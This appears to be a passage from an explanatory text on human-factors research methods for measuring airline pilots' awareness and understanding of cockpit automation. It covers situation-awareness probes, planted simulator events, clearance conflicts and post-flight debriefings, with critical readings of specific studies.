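Other researchers have developed more standardised ways of asking these questions. They mostly study situation awareness, which they define as noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Mode awareness is the part that concerns the automation.

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed. The researchers stop the simulation at unpredictable moments and blank the displays. The pilot then answers questions about the situation, and the researchers compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation. In the descent with the 12,000-foot restriction, they might stop the simulation when the aircraft reaches 20,000 feet and ask for the active mode, the current rate of descent and the altitude at which the aircraft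 will cross the point.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible. Researchers ask one question at a time and record whether the pilot answers correctly and how long the answer takes. A pilot who already knows the active mode, or knows exactly where to find it, should answer faster than one who has to search.

With SAGAT, a pilot has to answer from memory. Someone who never memorises the rate of descent, because it is always on the display, may score badly despite flying well. With SPAM, a pilot who has ignored the mode for ten minutes can read it off the display when the question comes, and only a slow response indicates that he didn't already know it. He then knows the mode, so his later actions no longer show what he would have done without the question. The same can happen after a SAGAT freeze if he checks the mode as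 soon as the displays return.

SPAM questions also compete with flying for the pilot's attention. Researchers can limit this by letting pilots postpone a question until they are ready, but pilots will then tend to answer in calmer moments. The data will therefore lack answers from busy moments, when awareness is most likely to fail. With SAGAT, researchers choose when to ask, but they interrupt the pilot's work to do so.

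Sarter and Woods have a more basic objection to SAGAT. Pilots can infer from a question which information is relevant, and the question can remind them of knowledge they would not have used unprompted. Their answers therefore show what they can recall when asked, but not what they would think of in flight. The abandoned takeoff supports this objection, since three pilots remembered the autothrottle only after a direct question. It also shows that Sarter and Woods's own method has the same weakness. They could detect the effect of the prompt only because they had asked an open question first.

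Dao, Brandt and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness*, tried to combine the advantages of SAGAT and SPAM. Airline pilots resolved conflicts with other aircraft in scenarios of about three minutes. In one condition they had to carry out a solution that the software proposed, in another they could modify it, and in a third they worked out their own. The questions came after the scenario stopped, so they could not interfere with the task, but the displays stayed on, so the pilots did not have to rely on memory.

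Accuracy and response time gave different results. The 12 pilots in the analysis answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly with the fully automated solution, 69 per cent when they could modify it and 72 per cent without it, and these differences were not statistically significant. But they took about 27 seconds to answer after the fully automated condition, against 20 and 18 seconds after the other two. Dao and colleagues concluded that pilots were less aware when the solution was fully automated, and that response time may be the more sensitive measure.

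However, the automated condition always came first, so the pilots may have become faster with practice. Dao and colleagues checked for this and found no improvement between the first and second halves of that condition. That makes a general practice effect less likely, but the pilots learned to use the route-planning tool only after the automated trials, and this training could have taught them where to find the answers. The analysis also excluded five of the original 17 pilots because they had difficulty learning the display and the tools. Those pilots may have had the most to reveal about misunderstanding.

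*Pilot Situation Awareness of Commercial Aircraft Flight Management Systems* (Smith, 2000) adapted SAGAT to the subject Sarter and Woods had studied. Smith wrote questions about the state of the flight management system and put them to experienced airline pilots, but completed too few evaluations to reach a firm conclusion.

### Do the answers measure what they should?

SAGAT performed best in the largest comparison. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 243 studies and calculated how often each method detected a difference that the researchers had expected, for example between two displays. SAGAT did so in 94 per cent of cases and SPAM in 64 per cent. Real-time probes, the category closest to the questions that Sarter and Woods asked, did so in 73 per cent. The SAGAT figure covers only studies that used the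 method as intended, and across all 152 SAGAT studies it was 85.5 per cent.

Endsley also looked for side effects. SPAM questions harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT. This is reassuring about the freezes, but they may still change what pilots pay attention to. The questions could lead a pilot to start watching the mode annunciations, even if the flight path stays the same.

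Endsley has an interest in the success of her own method, and other researchers have challenged her statistics. Her review first appeared online in 2019, and Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to its use of statistical significance to score and select earlier results, which exaggerates the strength of the link between awareness and performance. In a study of 20 pilots, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the true correlation were 0.26, the average of only the significant positive results from such studies would be above 0.44.

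The figure of 0.26 comes from a meta-analysis by Bakdash and co-authors (2021), which combined 678 results from 77 papers and covered ten measures of situation awareness. At that correlation, differences in measured awareness account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects was −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the association between awareness and task performance as moderate and positive.

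A weak correlation between pilots' answers and their performance does not by itself show that the questions are poor measures of awareness, though some of them probably are. Performance is a doubtful standard for judging the questions, because pilots can succeed without understanding the automation and fail despite understanding it. Answers that measure understanding should therefore sometimes differ from success rates. In an easy scenario, even a good measure would probably correlate weakly with performance, as a bad measure would in any scenario.

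A better test is whether pilots who answer correctly cope better when the situation changes and the steps they usually follow stop working. In the invented figures used earlier, understanding raised the success rate from 70 to 95 per cent in the original scenario but from 10 to 90 per cent in the new one. A question that measures understanding well should therefore predict success much better in the new scenario than in the original. An average over hundreds of mixed tasks would hide that difference.

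*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews, recommends SAGAT as the current best practice, although it reports that evidence of reliability is limited for most methods and inconsistent for SAGAT. The recommendation is reasonable for researchers who want to know whether pilots are tracking the current situation and can predict the next few minutes. It is less suited to the abandoned takeoff, where the issue is whether the pilot understood the reason for an action. SAGAT answers are easy to score because the simulator records the correct altitude or mode, but it has no comparable record of why a pilot would disconnect the autothrottle. The pilot who thought disconnecting it was standard procedure could have correctly named the active mode, the speed and his next action, and only the follow-up question revealed that he did not know the reason for that action.

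## Events planted in the scenario

Researchers can test pilots' understanding without prompting them with a question by planting a probe event in the scenario, such as a change of runway or a failed instrument. They choose events to which pilots who understand the automation should respond differently from pilots who do not. Sarter and Woods used a simple one when they switched off the glideslope at 3,000 feet.

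### Building a probe event

Researchers start with a suspected misunderstanding, which they can find in surveys, incident reports or observations of training. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a good candidate on the Boeing 757. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the FMS deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the arrival. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which requires a new descent profile. But a controller may only be moving the aircraft to a parallel runway, and will then expect it to meet the old restrictions. According to Olson, pilots often don't notice the deletion.

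The researchers then look for a situation in which the right and wrong mental models lead to different actions. In the descent with the 12,000-foot restriction, the controller could assign a parallel runway shortly before the descent begins. A pilot who knows about the deletion will enter the restriction again, while one who thinks it is still in the computer will let Vertical Navigation fly the descent. The runway change alone is not enough, because the computer's path might cross the point at 13,000 feet even without the restriction, and a pilot who did nothing would succeed. The researchers have to work out where the uncorrected aircraft will go and choose a point that it would cross well below 12,000 feet.

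Researchers should fix the scoring before anyone flies. For this scenario, they would need a list of acceptable actions (re-entering the restriction, or levelling off at 12,000 feet in another mode), a deadline, and a rule for pilots who never meet the problem because they were already using another mode. If they decide afterwards, they may score ambiguous responses to match their expectations. The list should also allow for sensible reasons to act slowly. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, give two reasons why a pilot might leave a misbehaving autopilot connected. Some organisations prefer their pilots to work with the autopilot if the fault is mild, and a pilot who owns the aircraft may want to watch the fault in order to describe it to a technician.

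Some pilots will pass without knowing about the deletion, for example because they review every restriction after any change to the route. The researchers can identify them by adding a route change that does not affect the restrictions. A pilot who reviews the whole list after both changes has a sound habit, but one who does so only after the runway change probably knows about the deletion.

Finally, the researchers test the event on a few people. Nearly all the instructors who know about the deletion should pass, and nearly all the pilots who don't should fail. If the instructors fail too, the deadline is probably too tight or the workload too high. If the uninformed pilots pass, either the scenario reveals the answer or the automation is correcting their mistake.

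The gap between the two groups' success rates also determines how many pilots the study needs. The formula given earlier divides by this gap to estimate the share of pilots who understand, so a small gap magnifies any error in the overall success rate. With the invented rates of 95 and 70 per cent, an error of 10 percentage points in the overall success rate becomes an error of 40 points in the estimated share. With rates of 90 and 10 per cent, it becomes 12.5 points. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so the event with the smaller gap would need roughly ten times as many pilots for an equally precise estimate.

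### Clearances with a conflict in them

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, the study of uninformed consent described earlier, Boeing 757 pilots met a different planted conflict in each of their eight descents. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides such conflicts into two kinds. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another constraint or regulation, or be impossible, as when a controller tells a crew to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries out the clearance in an undesirable way. In the case of the deleted altitude restrictions, it did more.

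A pilot can detect a goal conflict by comparing the clearance with the current altitude or the rules, without knowing much about the automation. Detecting an implementation conflict requires knowing what the automation should do. The pilots were worse at detecting implementation conflicts, which suggests that their difficulty was partly in predicting the automation, not just in paying attention.

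Pilots of highly automated aircraft had particular trouble when the automation did more than they expected, which Olson attributes to how they monitor it. They mostly check specific indications to confirm that what they expected has happened. For example, a pilot who has changed the runway checks that the new runway is there, but has no particular reason to check the altitude restrictions.

Besides time pressure, trust affected detection. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and to low trust in the automation. A pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second link is more surprising, because distrust might lead pilots to check more carefully. Perhaps distrustful pilots use the automation less and so know less about how it behaves, but that is a guess.

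More experience did not always help pilots detect inappropriate behaviour by the automation. Those with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to detect it. Olson suggests they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to replace it. The experienced pilots in the 737-300 experiment averaged about 1,000 hours, which is within this range.

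The displays and the way the clearance reached the computer also mattered. Controllers sent clearances to the cockpit as digital messages over a data link, and one version of the system loaded them into the FMS and the mode control panel automatically. Pilots using that version were less likely to detect the impossible "descent", apparently because they were less aware of their current altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to intervene or did the wrong thing, such as troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

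A pilot can be right to refuse a clearance for reasons unrelated to the conflict, such as having too little time to comply or distrusting the new system. Olson and Sarter therefore drew on verbal protocols, which are records of what people say about their thinking, as well as on what the pilots did. The pages that pilots opened on the FMS are another useful check, but opening the right page does not prove that a pilot detected the error. Nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page with the information needed to detect one error still missed it, which Olson attributes to a cluttered layout full of similar-looking numbers. A pilot who intervened without opening that page probably had some reason other than the error.

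Pilots can also err by failing to act. In their full-mission study of the Airbus A320, Sarter and Woods found that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on what was then one of the most advanced airliners. Pilots also appeared to have more opportunities to intervene late or not at all. Sarter and Woods thought this might be because the A320's systems were more autonomous and more closely connected. A researcher who records only wrong actions on such an aircraft will miss much of what goes wrong, so the scoring has to specify when a pilot should have acted.

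### Noticing, handling and understanding

A formal model of the automation can also help identify possible misunderstandings. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) designed an autopilot and represented it as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between states. One token marked the autopilot's actual state, and another marked the state the pilot would believe it was in, given his inputs and the feedback he had noticed. If the autopilot changes state and the pilot doesn't notice, the tokens separate, and any step that requires both in the original state can no longer happen. The researchers searched the diagram for steps that could be blocked this way, found three, and turned each into an event.

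Ten general aviation pilots, with between 55 and 12,000 hours of flying, then flew a 15-minute scenario in a moving simulator:

- **Climb after takeoff.** A controller told the pilot to level off immediately because of another aircraft 600 feet above. The pilot had just received an instruction to accelerate, which brought the aircraft within five knots of its maximum speed. To prevent an overspeed, the autopilot climbed at 1,000 feet a minute, towards the other aircraft.
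- **Disconnection.** Just below the target altitude of 11,000 feet, a strong wind briefly pushed the aircraft over its maximum speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft kept climbing. The overspeed alarm suppressed the alarm that normally accompanies a disconnection.
- **Interrupted descent.** During a descent, the controller asked for a higher speed, again close to the maximum. The overspeed protection required a climb, but the target altitude was below the aircraft. The autopilot responded to the contradiction by levelling off.

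Pizziol and colleagues scored detection from what pilots said or did at the time, and handling from whether the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the intended flight path. They also asked each pilot afterwards what had happened.

| Event | Faced it | Detected it | Handled it correctly | What pilots said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb after takeoff | 9 | 2 | 1 | The 8 who failed said they had noticed neither the mode change nor the altitude error |
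| Disconnection | 10 | 10 | 7 | All had been watching the altimeter closely |
| Interrupted descent | 9 | 8 | 1 | Only one said he understood; the others thought the autopilot had failed |

The counts in the paper's summary are slightly different. In the summary, eight pilots failed to notice the climb after takeoff, but the individual results show seven. The eighth seems to be a pilot whom the researchers scored as detecting the problem, although he or she took no useful action and afterwards reported noticing nothing. The summary also has every pilot detecting the interrupted descent, but the individual results include one who did not.

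Pilots who detected a problem did not always handle it correctly. All ten noticed that something was wrong when the autopilot disconnected, and they only had to press one button to fix it, but three still strayed more than 500 feet from the target altitude. Responding quickly did not guarantee success either. Two of those three took their first relevant action within ten seconds, while two other pilots waited 25 and 26 seconds and succeeded.

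In the interrupted descent, most pilots saw the aircraft level off but could not explain why. Some blamed a fault, but the autopilot was following its rules. The pilots who troubleshot the autopilot in Olson's simulator made a similar mistake. A researcher who recorded only detection would have concluded that eight of the nine pilots coped well.

However, the handling scores depend heavily on the deadlines. The planned descent was 1,000 feet a minute, so an aircraft that levels off is 500 feet too high after about 30 seconds. The successful pilot took 25 seconds to act, and another who took 27 seconds failed. After takeoff the margin was 100 feet, which an aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet a minute uses up in six seconds. The one pilot who stayed within it did so despite taking nine seconds to act, presumably because the climb took time to build up. The disconnection left pilots about half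 a minute to respond, if the aircraft kept climbing at the assigned 1,500 feet a minute. The time available may therefore explain some of the difference between one success in nine and seven in ten.

All the pilots had shown shortly before the flight that they knew the rules. They had studied the autopilot's logic until they could recall it at least twice, then trained for an hour in the simulator, where the experimenters provoked an overspeed climb, an automatic disconnection and an inconsistent altitude setting, and had the pilots explain each situation and recover from it. Eight of the nine pilots who faced the climb after takeoff still failed to stop it. They said they had been busy entering the controller's instructions. Pilots who had never learned the rule could hardly have done much worse, so failing this event is weak evidence that a pilot doesn't know the rule, and better evidence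 that pilots fail to notice a mode change when they are busy.

The interrupted descent reveals more about the pilots' understanding, because they had more time and almost all of them noticed the problem. It combined two rules that the training appears to have covered separately, the overspeed climb and the inconsistent altitude setting. Most pilots apparently knew each rule but could not work out what the two would do together.

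No pilot managed all three situations. One handled the climb after takeoff and the disconnection but not the interrupted descent, and another handled the disconnection and the interrupted descent but not the climb. A third anticipated the climb and reduced speed to avoid it, then handled the disconnection, but he could not resolve the interrupted descent. The sample is small, but it suggests that a researcher should not treat one event as a test of whether a pilot understands the automation as a whole.

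Another pilot did not follow the controller's instruction to accelerate, so his aircraft never came close enough to its maximum speed for the autopilot to react, and he never faced the interrupted descent. If the researchers had scored only whether the descent continued as planned, he would probably have passed because of his mistake. They left him out of the results for that event.

### Would pilots respond this way in service?

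Events planted in a simulator scenario happen much more often there than in real flights. Beringer and Harris gave each of their 29 pilots four autopilot malfunctions in a flight that averaged 1.2 hours, although they thought many general aviation pilots had probably never experienced one.

A probe event measures only how pilots respond once a situation has arisen. An airline can combine the result with a separate estimate of how often the situation arises. If half of all pilots fail an event that occurs on one flight in 10,000, the failure will occur on about one flight in 20,000.

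This calculation assumes that pilots respond in the simulator as they would on an ordinary flight, but frequent events may change how they respond. A pilot who has seen three malfunctions in an hour will probably watch more closely for a fourth. Researchers can keep planted events rare, but then they collect less data about each person. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system that made only two errors in each time-pressure condition, so that it would be about as accurate as a modern system. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced participants' accuracy by 44 per cent under high time pressure and 31 per cent under low. The effect of time pressure was not statistically significant, but two errors per condition provided little data. Researchers could keep events rare and still collect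 enough data by recruiting more participants and giving each of them only one or two events.

Pilots may expect trouble simply because they are in a simulator, even before they have met an event. As a cover story, Beringer and Harris told their pilots that the study was about routine autopilot use and which features were useful. The pilots also had to talk to air traffic control and look out for other aircraft, so they had plenty to do besides watching the autopilot. When the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft too far, half the pilots disconnected it within eight seconds, but the slowest took 107 seconds.

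A cover story probably stops working after the first obvious malfunction, so each pilot's response to the first event is the best guide to ordinary behaviour. Researchers can vary which event comes first and report first-event results separately.

Pizziol and colleagues told their pilots that they would meet abnormal situations. This should have made the pilots more watchful, yet seven of nine missed the climb after takeoff. When pilots expect trouble and still miss an event, the expectation cannot explain the failure. Their successes are harder to interpret, because they might have missed the same event on an ordinary flight.

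Expecting trouble can also make pilots intervene when nothing is wrong. A pilot in the 757 experiment who refused every clearance would have avoided every conflict. Researchers should include ordinary clearances and uneventful descents, and count how often pilots refuse or override them. If a pilot detects all eight conflicts but also refuses half of the sound clearances, the perfect detection score reflects suspicion more than understanding.

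Early events can also affect later ones, for instance by teaching pilots about the system or leaving them preoccupied. Beringer and Harris left 13 to 15 minutes between malfunctions and placed one, a pitch trim failure, during the approach for half the pilots and during a climb for the others. In the three-conflict experiment, every pilot met the events in the same order, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The disconnection, for example, might have reminded pilots of the overspeed rules shortly before the interrupted descent. Three events can come in six orders, so 12 pilots would have allowed two for each order.

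A contrived event may also test something trivial, especially when researchers derive it from a formal model, because the analysis can find a hidden mode change without showing whether it matters. Pizziol and colleagues partly answer this objection by illustrating each abnormal behaviour to their pilots with a real flight on which it had confused the crew. The runway change on the 757 is also a reasonable choice, since controllers do move aircraft to parallel runways and expect them to keep to the altitude restrictions. However, the researchers designed the autopilot in the three-conflict experiment themselves, basing it on several real ones, and the pilots had only just learned it. The results show how such misunderstandings can arise, but are a poor guide to how common these are among airline pilots.

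An important event can still be a poor test of whether participants understand the automation. In *Automation and Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, 2014), 60 non-pilots flew the last five minutes of a landing, during which there was a runway incursion. Forty-two failed to detect it. An obstructed runway is a serious hazard, but participants needed only to see it, so missing it does not reveal a misunderstanding of the automation.

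### Failures with more than one explanation

If pilots expect something to go wrong, researchers can make the problem hard to diagnose even after the pilots have noticed it. *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (Mohrmann and Field, 2017) describes such an experiment, which was part of a European research project in 2015. Mohrmann and Field revised the report on the experiment in June 2026. Fourteen crews of two flew an Airbus A320 or A330 simulator. The aircraft took off with faults in two backup flight control computers. These faults did not affect the flight and served as decoys.

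During the climb, the oil temperature in the right engine began to rise. If the crew kept climb thrust, the aircraft's warning system would eventually prompt them to shut that engine down. Lightning struck 14.5 minutes into the flight and damaged the thrust control of the left engine, which could then produce only very high thrust or, with the slats or landing gear extended, idle thrust. The autothrottle could still control the left engine, but the lightning had also disabled one autothrottle mode. Whenever the crew selected a common autopilot mode that relied on the disabled one, such as Vertical Speed, the autothrottle disconnected, and the left engine was again limited to very high or idle thrust.

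A crew that worked this out could avoid the modes that caused the disconnection. Otherwise, they would see the autothrottle work in some modes and drop out in others for no obvious reason. Crews could not tell which explanation was right just by expecting trouble, and they had several hours of fuel in which to investigate.

Following procedures was not always the best choice. The warning system might instruct the crew to shut down the right engine, but there was a case for keeping it running because the left engine was so hard to control. The crew also had to choose between returning to an airport with approaching thunderstorms and flying longer with an unreliable engine. Mohrmann and Field therefore scored each crew on 30 separate challenges and risks rather than on a single correct action.

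The researchers tested whether training crews in a new problem-solving strategy would help. Three crews had no special training, seven learned the strategy, and four learned it and also had a display of risk information. Safety performance did not clearly differ between the groups. Training alone did not produce the intended behaviour and sometimes produced the opposite, but the display led crews to plan more for contingencies. Across all 14 crews, those that managed their time well before tackling the problem and spent longer on uncertainties and contingencies tended to perform better, but these correlations were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

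With so few crews, the study could easily have missed a useful effect of the training. The scenario is also complex, so a crew that handles the approach badly may have misunderstood the autothrottle, trusted the wrong warning, followed one of the decoys or run short of time. The score on the 30 items shows where the crew had trouble, but not why. The runway change on the 757 is much less like a real emergency, but there are far fewer possible reasons for a pilot to fail to re-enter the restriction.

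## Debriefing after the flight

Researchers can see from a score where a crew had trouble, but they often have to ask the pilots why. They do this in a debriefing, a structured interview after the task about what the pilots noticed, expected, understood and intended. Because the task is over, the questions cannot distract the pilots or change what they did. However, the answers depend on memory, and by then the pilots usually know how the flight turned out.

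The twelve Boeing 747-400 pilots Nikolic and Sarter studied completed their scenario successfully but rarely diagnosed what had disturbed their flight path. Each pilot flew for an hour beside a confederate and faced three automation-related tasks and events likely to produce errors (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007, *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*). The researchers then compared each pilot's behaviour with a "canonical path" of detecting a disturbance, diagnosing its cause and recovering from it.

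Pilots seldom followed this path. They often detected a disturbance late, partly because of how the cockpit displays presented feedback, and the delay made the disturbance worse. Many then used generic, inefficient recovery methods and relied on high levels of automation to manage the consequences.

The pilots could succeed without diagnosing the problem because recovery mostly requires knowing where the aircraft should be. Suppose an aircraft stays level when it should begin its descent towards the 12,000-foot restriction. The pilot sees that he is too high, selects a steeper descent and meets the restriction. He still doesn't know why the aircraft stayed level, so the same thing can happen on his next flight.

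Nikolic and Sarter give two causes, gaps in knowledge and time pressure, which are hard to distinguish by watching pilots' behaviour. A pilot who doesn't know what caused the event and one who has no time to find out may both go straight to recovery. The researchers therefore used debriefings to probe what the pilots knew about the system. A pilot who can't explain the event even without time pressure probably lacks the knowledge, but one who can may have been short of time during the flight, may have failed then to think of what he knew, or may have worked it out since.

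### The order of the questions

Researchers can reduce that last ambiguity by asking open questions first. Take the runway change on the Boeing 757, which deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the arrival, and suppose that the pilot nevertheless crossed the point at 12,000 feet. A debriefing could go as follows:

1. **Free recall.** "Please take me through the descent in your own words." When the pilot stops: "Is there anything else you remember?"
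2. **Replay.** The researcher plays the recording from just before the runway change and pauses it after the pilot's next entry. "What was happening here?"
3. **What the pilot noticed and expected.** "What information were you using at this point?" Then: "What did you expect the aircraft to do next?"
4. **Reasons.** "What led you to make that entry?"
5. **Alternatives.** "If you had made no more entries after changing the runway, how would the aircraft have flown the rest of the descent?"
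6. **Direct knowledge.** "What does the FMS do with the arrival's altitude restrictions when a pilot enters a new runway?"

The researcher asks a series of questions, each revealing a little more than the last, to see how much help the pilot needed. Sarter and Woods did this when they asked about the abandoned takeoff.

The replay has to follow free recall because a recording helps pilots remember but also shows them displays they may never have looked at. A pilot who first mentions the missing restriction while watching the replay may be remembering it or noticing it for the first time. The researcher should note whether each statement came before or after the replay began.

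The fourth and fifth questions can expose inadvertent compliance. Imagine three pilots who all crossed the point at 12,000 feet. The first says that changing the runway deletes the restrictions, so she typed hers back in. The second reviews the restrictions after every change to the route, a habit that will protect him on most flights. He found one missing and restored it, but thinks he must have deleted it himself. The third thought the restriction was still in the computer, and the aircraft levelled off at 12,000 feet only because, by luck, he had not yet lowered the altitude on the panel.

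The researcher can check the pilot's answer to the fifth question by running the simulator again without his later entries and seeing where the aircraft goes. But pilots may work out the answer during the debriefing, so a correct prediction shows only that the pilot can reason about the automation when given time, not that he did so during the descent.

The wording of the questions matters as much as their order. A pilot who is asked "Did you notice that the restriction had gone?" learns that it had gone. "Why didn't you check?" implies that he should have checked, and invites him to defend himself. "What led you to do that?" works for both good and bad actions, provided the researcher asks it about both. Asking about an uneventful part of the flight also helps, because otherwise pilots can infer that something went wrong wherever the researcher stops the recording. The researcher should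 say at the start that "I don't remember" is an acceptable answer, since a pilot who feels obliged to answer will probably guess.

### Three crews off their heading

*Study on Aeroplane State Awareness during Go-Around* (2013), by the French accident investigation authority (BEA), shows how much the reasons behind similar errors can differ. The BEA began the study after three fatal accidents in 2009 and 2010. It counted at least 25 accidents and serious incidents between 1985 and 2010 in which crews lost control of the flight path during a go-around (an abandoned landing) or in similar circumstances. The fatal accidents killed 954 people.

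In the simulator experiment reported in *Go-around manoeuver* (Rome, Adam and colleagues, 2012), eleven crews from three French airlines flew a two-hour scenario in a Boeing 777 or Airbus A330 simulator without knowing its purpose. They then had a 90-minute debriefing based on self-confrontation, in which people comment on a record of their own activity.

The first go-around began at 200 feet, when a controller said the runway was occupied. The controller also told ten of the eleven crews to turn left to a heading of 340 degrees and climb to only 2,500 feet, which differed from the published procedure. All eleven crews set the right thrust, engaged the go-around mode and retracted the flaps one step without major difficulty, so a researcher who scored only the start of the go-around would have recorded eleven successes.

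Three of the ten crews then strayed well away from the assigned heading:

- **To 300 degrees.** The pilot who was not flying read back 340 correctly but entered 240. His colleague checked that the heading mode was active and followed the guidance towards the wrong heading. Neither noticed until the controller told them.
- **To 320 degrees.** The crew had selected the right heading, but the flying pilot turned left without following the flight director's guidance. In the debriefing he said he had been unsure of the heading. He could see the guidance pointing right when he knew he had to go left. His colleague had been monitoring speed and altitude and said he did not see the guidance.
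- **To 325 degrees, then round to 030.** The crew had set 340 but were in navigation mode, which follows the programmed route, when they thought they were in heading mode. After the first overshoot, the flying pilot followed the guidance for the wrong route and ended up 50 degrees to the right of the assigned heading.

Only the third is clearly a mode error. Rome and colleagues describe what is probably the same crew elsewhere. The flying pilot did not realise that the heading mode was already active and asked the other pilot to pull the knob that engages it. The other pilot pushed the knob instead, which engaged the navigation mode, and neither noticed the mistake.

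The debriefing added most in the second case. The flight data alone might suggest that the pilot did not understand the flight director or had not looked at it. His account suggests that he saw it and deliberately disregarded it because it conflicted with what he remembered of the instruction. In the first case the recording was more useful, because neither pilot could have reported an error that neither had noticed. The third crew's belief about the mode also has to be checked against the recording, because an interviewer who had only the crew's word would have concluded that they were in heading mode.

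Much of what the pilots said matched what they had done. Almost all the non-flying pilots reported trouble keeping up with their tasks, and the recordings show that crews took 20 to 51 seconds to select the new altitude. More than half called the controller back to clarify the instruction. One go-around involved nine successive mode changes, and crews announced the later changes much less fully than the earlier ones.

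Pilots' statements about their priorities are harder to check. Almost all the pilots who had been flying named pitch, thrust and the flight path, while the other pilots gave longer and more varied lists. A pilot giving such a list might be recalling the flight or his training. This is more of a concern because the crews had flown two more go-arounds before anyone interviewed them about the first.

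### Reasons without a measurable effect

In the French study, pilots mostly described what had happened. Pilots' statements about what influenced them are harder to judge. *Negative transfer of training* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested whether instructors do harm when, to save time, they overrule a trainee's correct decision. It divided 38 airline pilots into two groups of 19.

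During practice, pilots in one group should have abandoned the approach on two occasions, first when they lost sight of the runway and then when they heard a warning that they were too close to terrain. The instructor told them to continue both times, but said after the terrain warning that they should normally respond to it. The control group practised without these events. Both groups then flew an approach to Sion, an airport in the Swiss mountains, during which the terrain warning sounded unexpectedly.

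Thirteen of the 19 overruled pilots responded to the warning, compared with 12 of the 19 controls. Landman and colleagues found that the overruling had no significant effect on any performance measure for the warning. Yet six of the overruled pilots wrote afterwards that the practice session had influenced their decision.

According to the report's abstract, 32 per cent of the participating pilots were confused. This is too high, because the figure refers to six pilots, who are 16 per cent of all 38, and the detailed results link only two of the six to confusion and hesitation. Those two responded after 6.6 and 4.7 seconds, compared with a group average of 2.7. The other four ignored the warning and continued the approach, although one of them also sounds confused, since he wondered whether he was still allowed to ignore the warning and found it scary to continue.

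If the overruling caused all four to continue, without it 17 of the 19 would have responded, compared with 12 of 19 in the control group. That is possible with such small groups, but it's more likely that some of the four would have continued anyway. All four also mentioned that they could see outside, the reason control pilots gave for continuing. Practice may have given these pilots an additional justification for a decision they would have made without it.

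This explanation fits one of the four pilots less well. That pilot wrote that company policy is always to perform the escape manoeuvre, but that he or she had treated the exercise as an instruction specific to the airport. This is good evidence that the practice session affected at least one decision.

The comparison between the groups doesn't show that the effect was zero, either. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in response rates runs from 25 percentage points fewer responses in the overruled group to 35 points more. Landman and colleagues note that two brief interventions may have been too weak to change the behaviour of professional pilots. The comments are a reason to run a larger experiment, but we can't tell from them how often the overruling changed what pilots did.

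The pilots' comments carry some weight because of how the researchers collected them. After each test scenario, the pilots described their thoughts and actions in order from when they noticed the event. They did not yet know the experiment's true purpose, and nobody asked whether the practice session had affected them. A direct question would probably have produced more than six reports of an influence, but those reports would have been less convincing.

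The comments were more useful for distinguishing between pilots who had acted in similar ways. Some of those who responded flew the steep escape climb that the warning requires, while others flew an ordinary go-around, and Landman and colleagues had difficulty distinguishing the two manoeuvres using performance data. One control pilot explained that he chose an ordinary go-around because he saw no terrain ahead. Two overruled pilots wrote that they did not know the escape procedure for this aircraft. The first pilot needs a discussion of judgement, and the other two need instruction in the procedure.

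### What pilots can report about their own thinking

People can be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe what influenced a judgement and, when asked, offer a plausible cause instead. In one of their experiments, people chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

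A pilot could make the same kind of mistake. He might select Level Change because he used it on his last three descents, then tell the interviewer that he wanted to reduce his workload. That is a reasonable explanation, and he might give another pilot the same advice, but it isn't why he pressed the button. The overruled pilots may have made the opposite mistake, overestimating how much a memorable event during practice influenced their decision.

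The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon took a more favourable view of such reports in 1980. They argued that people can report accurately on information they were attending to, especially if they speak during the task or immediately after it. Reports become less reliable when people have to describe something they never attended to, or give an explanation instead of a memory.

If Ericsson and Simon are right, some answers to the six questions deserve more trust than others. When a pilot says what he was looking at and what he expected, he is reporting things he may well have had in mind. When he says why he acted, he may be partly reconstructing his reasons. His answer about what would otherwise have happened is evidence of his understanding now rather than a memory.

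For the same reason, a wrong explanation is usually more informative than a right one. A pilot who gives the correct reason may have known it in flight or worked it out afterwards, but one who gives a wrong reason despite having had time to think probably didn't know the correct one in flight. There are exceptions, since some people understand a system better than they can describe it.

Pilots can misremember even what was on the display. In one cockpit experiment, airline pilots flew scenarios in which they could show automation bias, that is, rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and checking information themselves. When they later described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. For example, a real engine fire normally produces several indications, so a pilot who acted on a false fire message could later recall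 the other indications too. In a debriefing, that pilot would seem to have checked the message against independent evidence.

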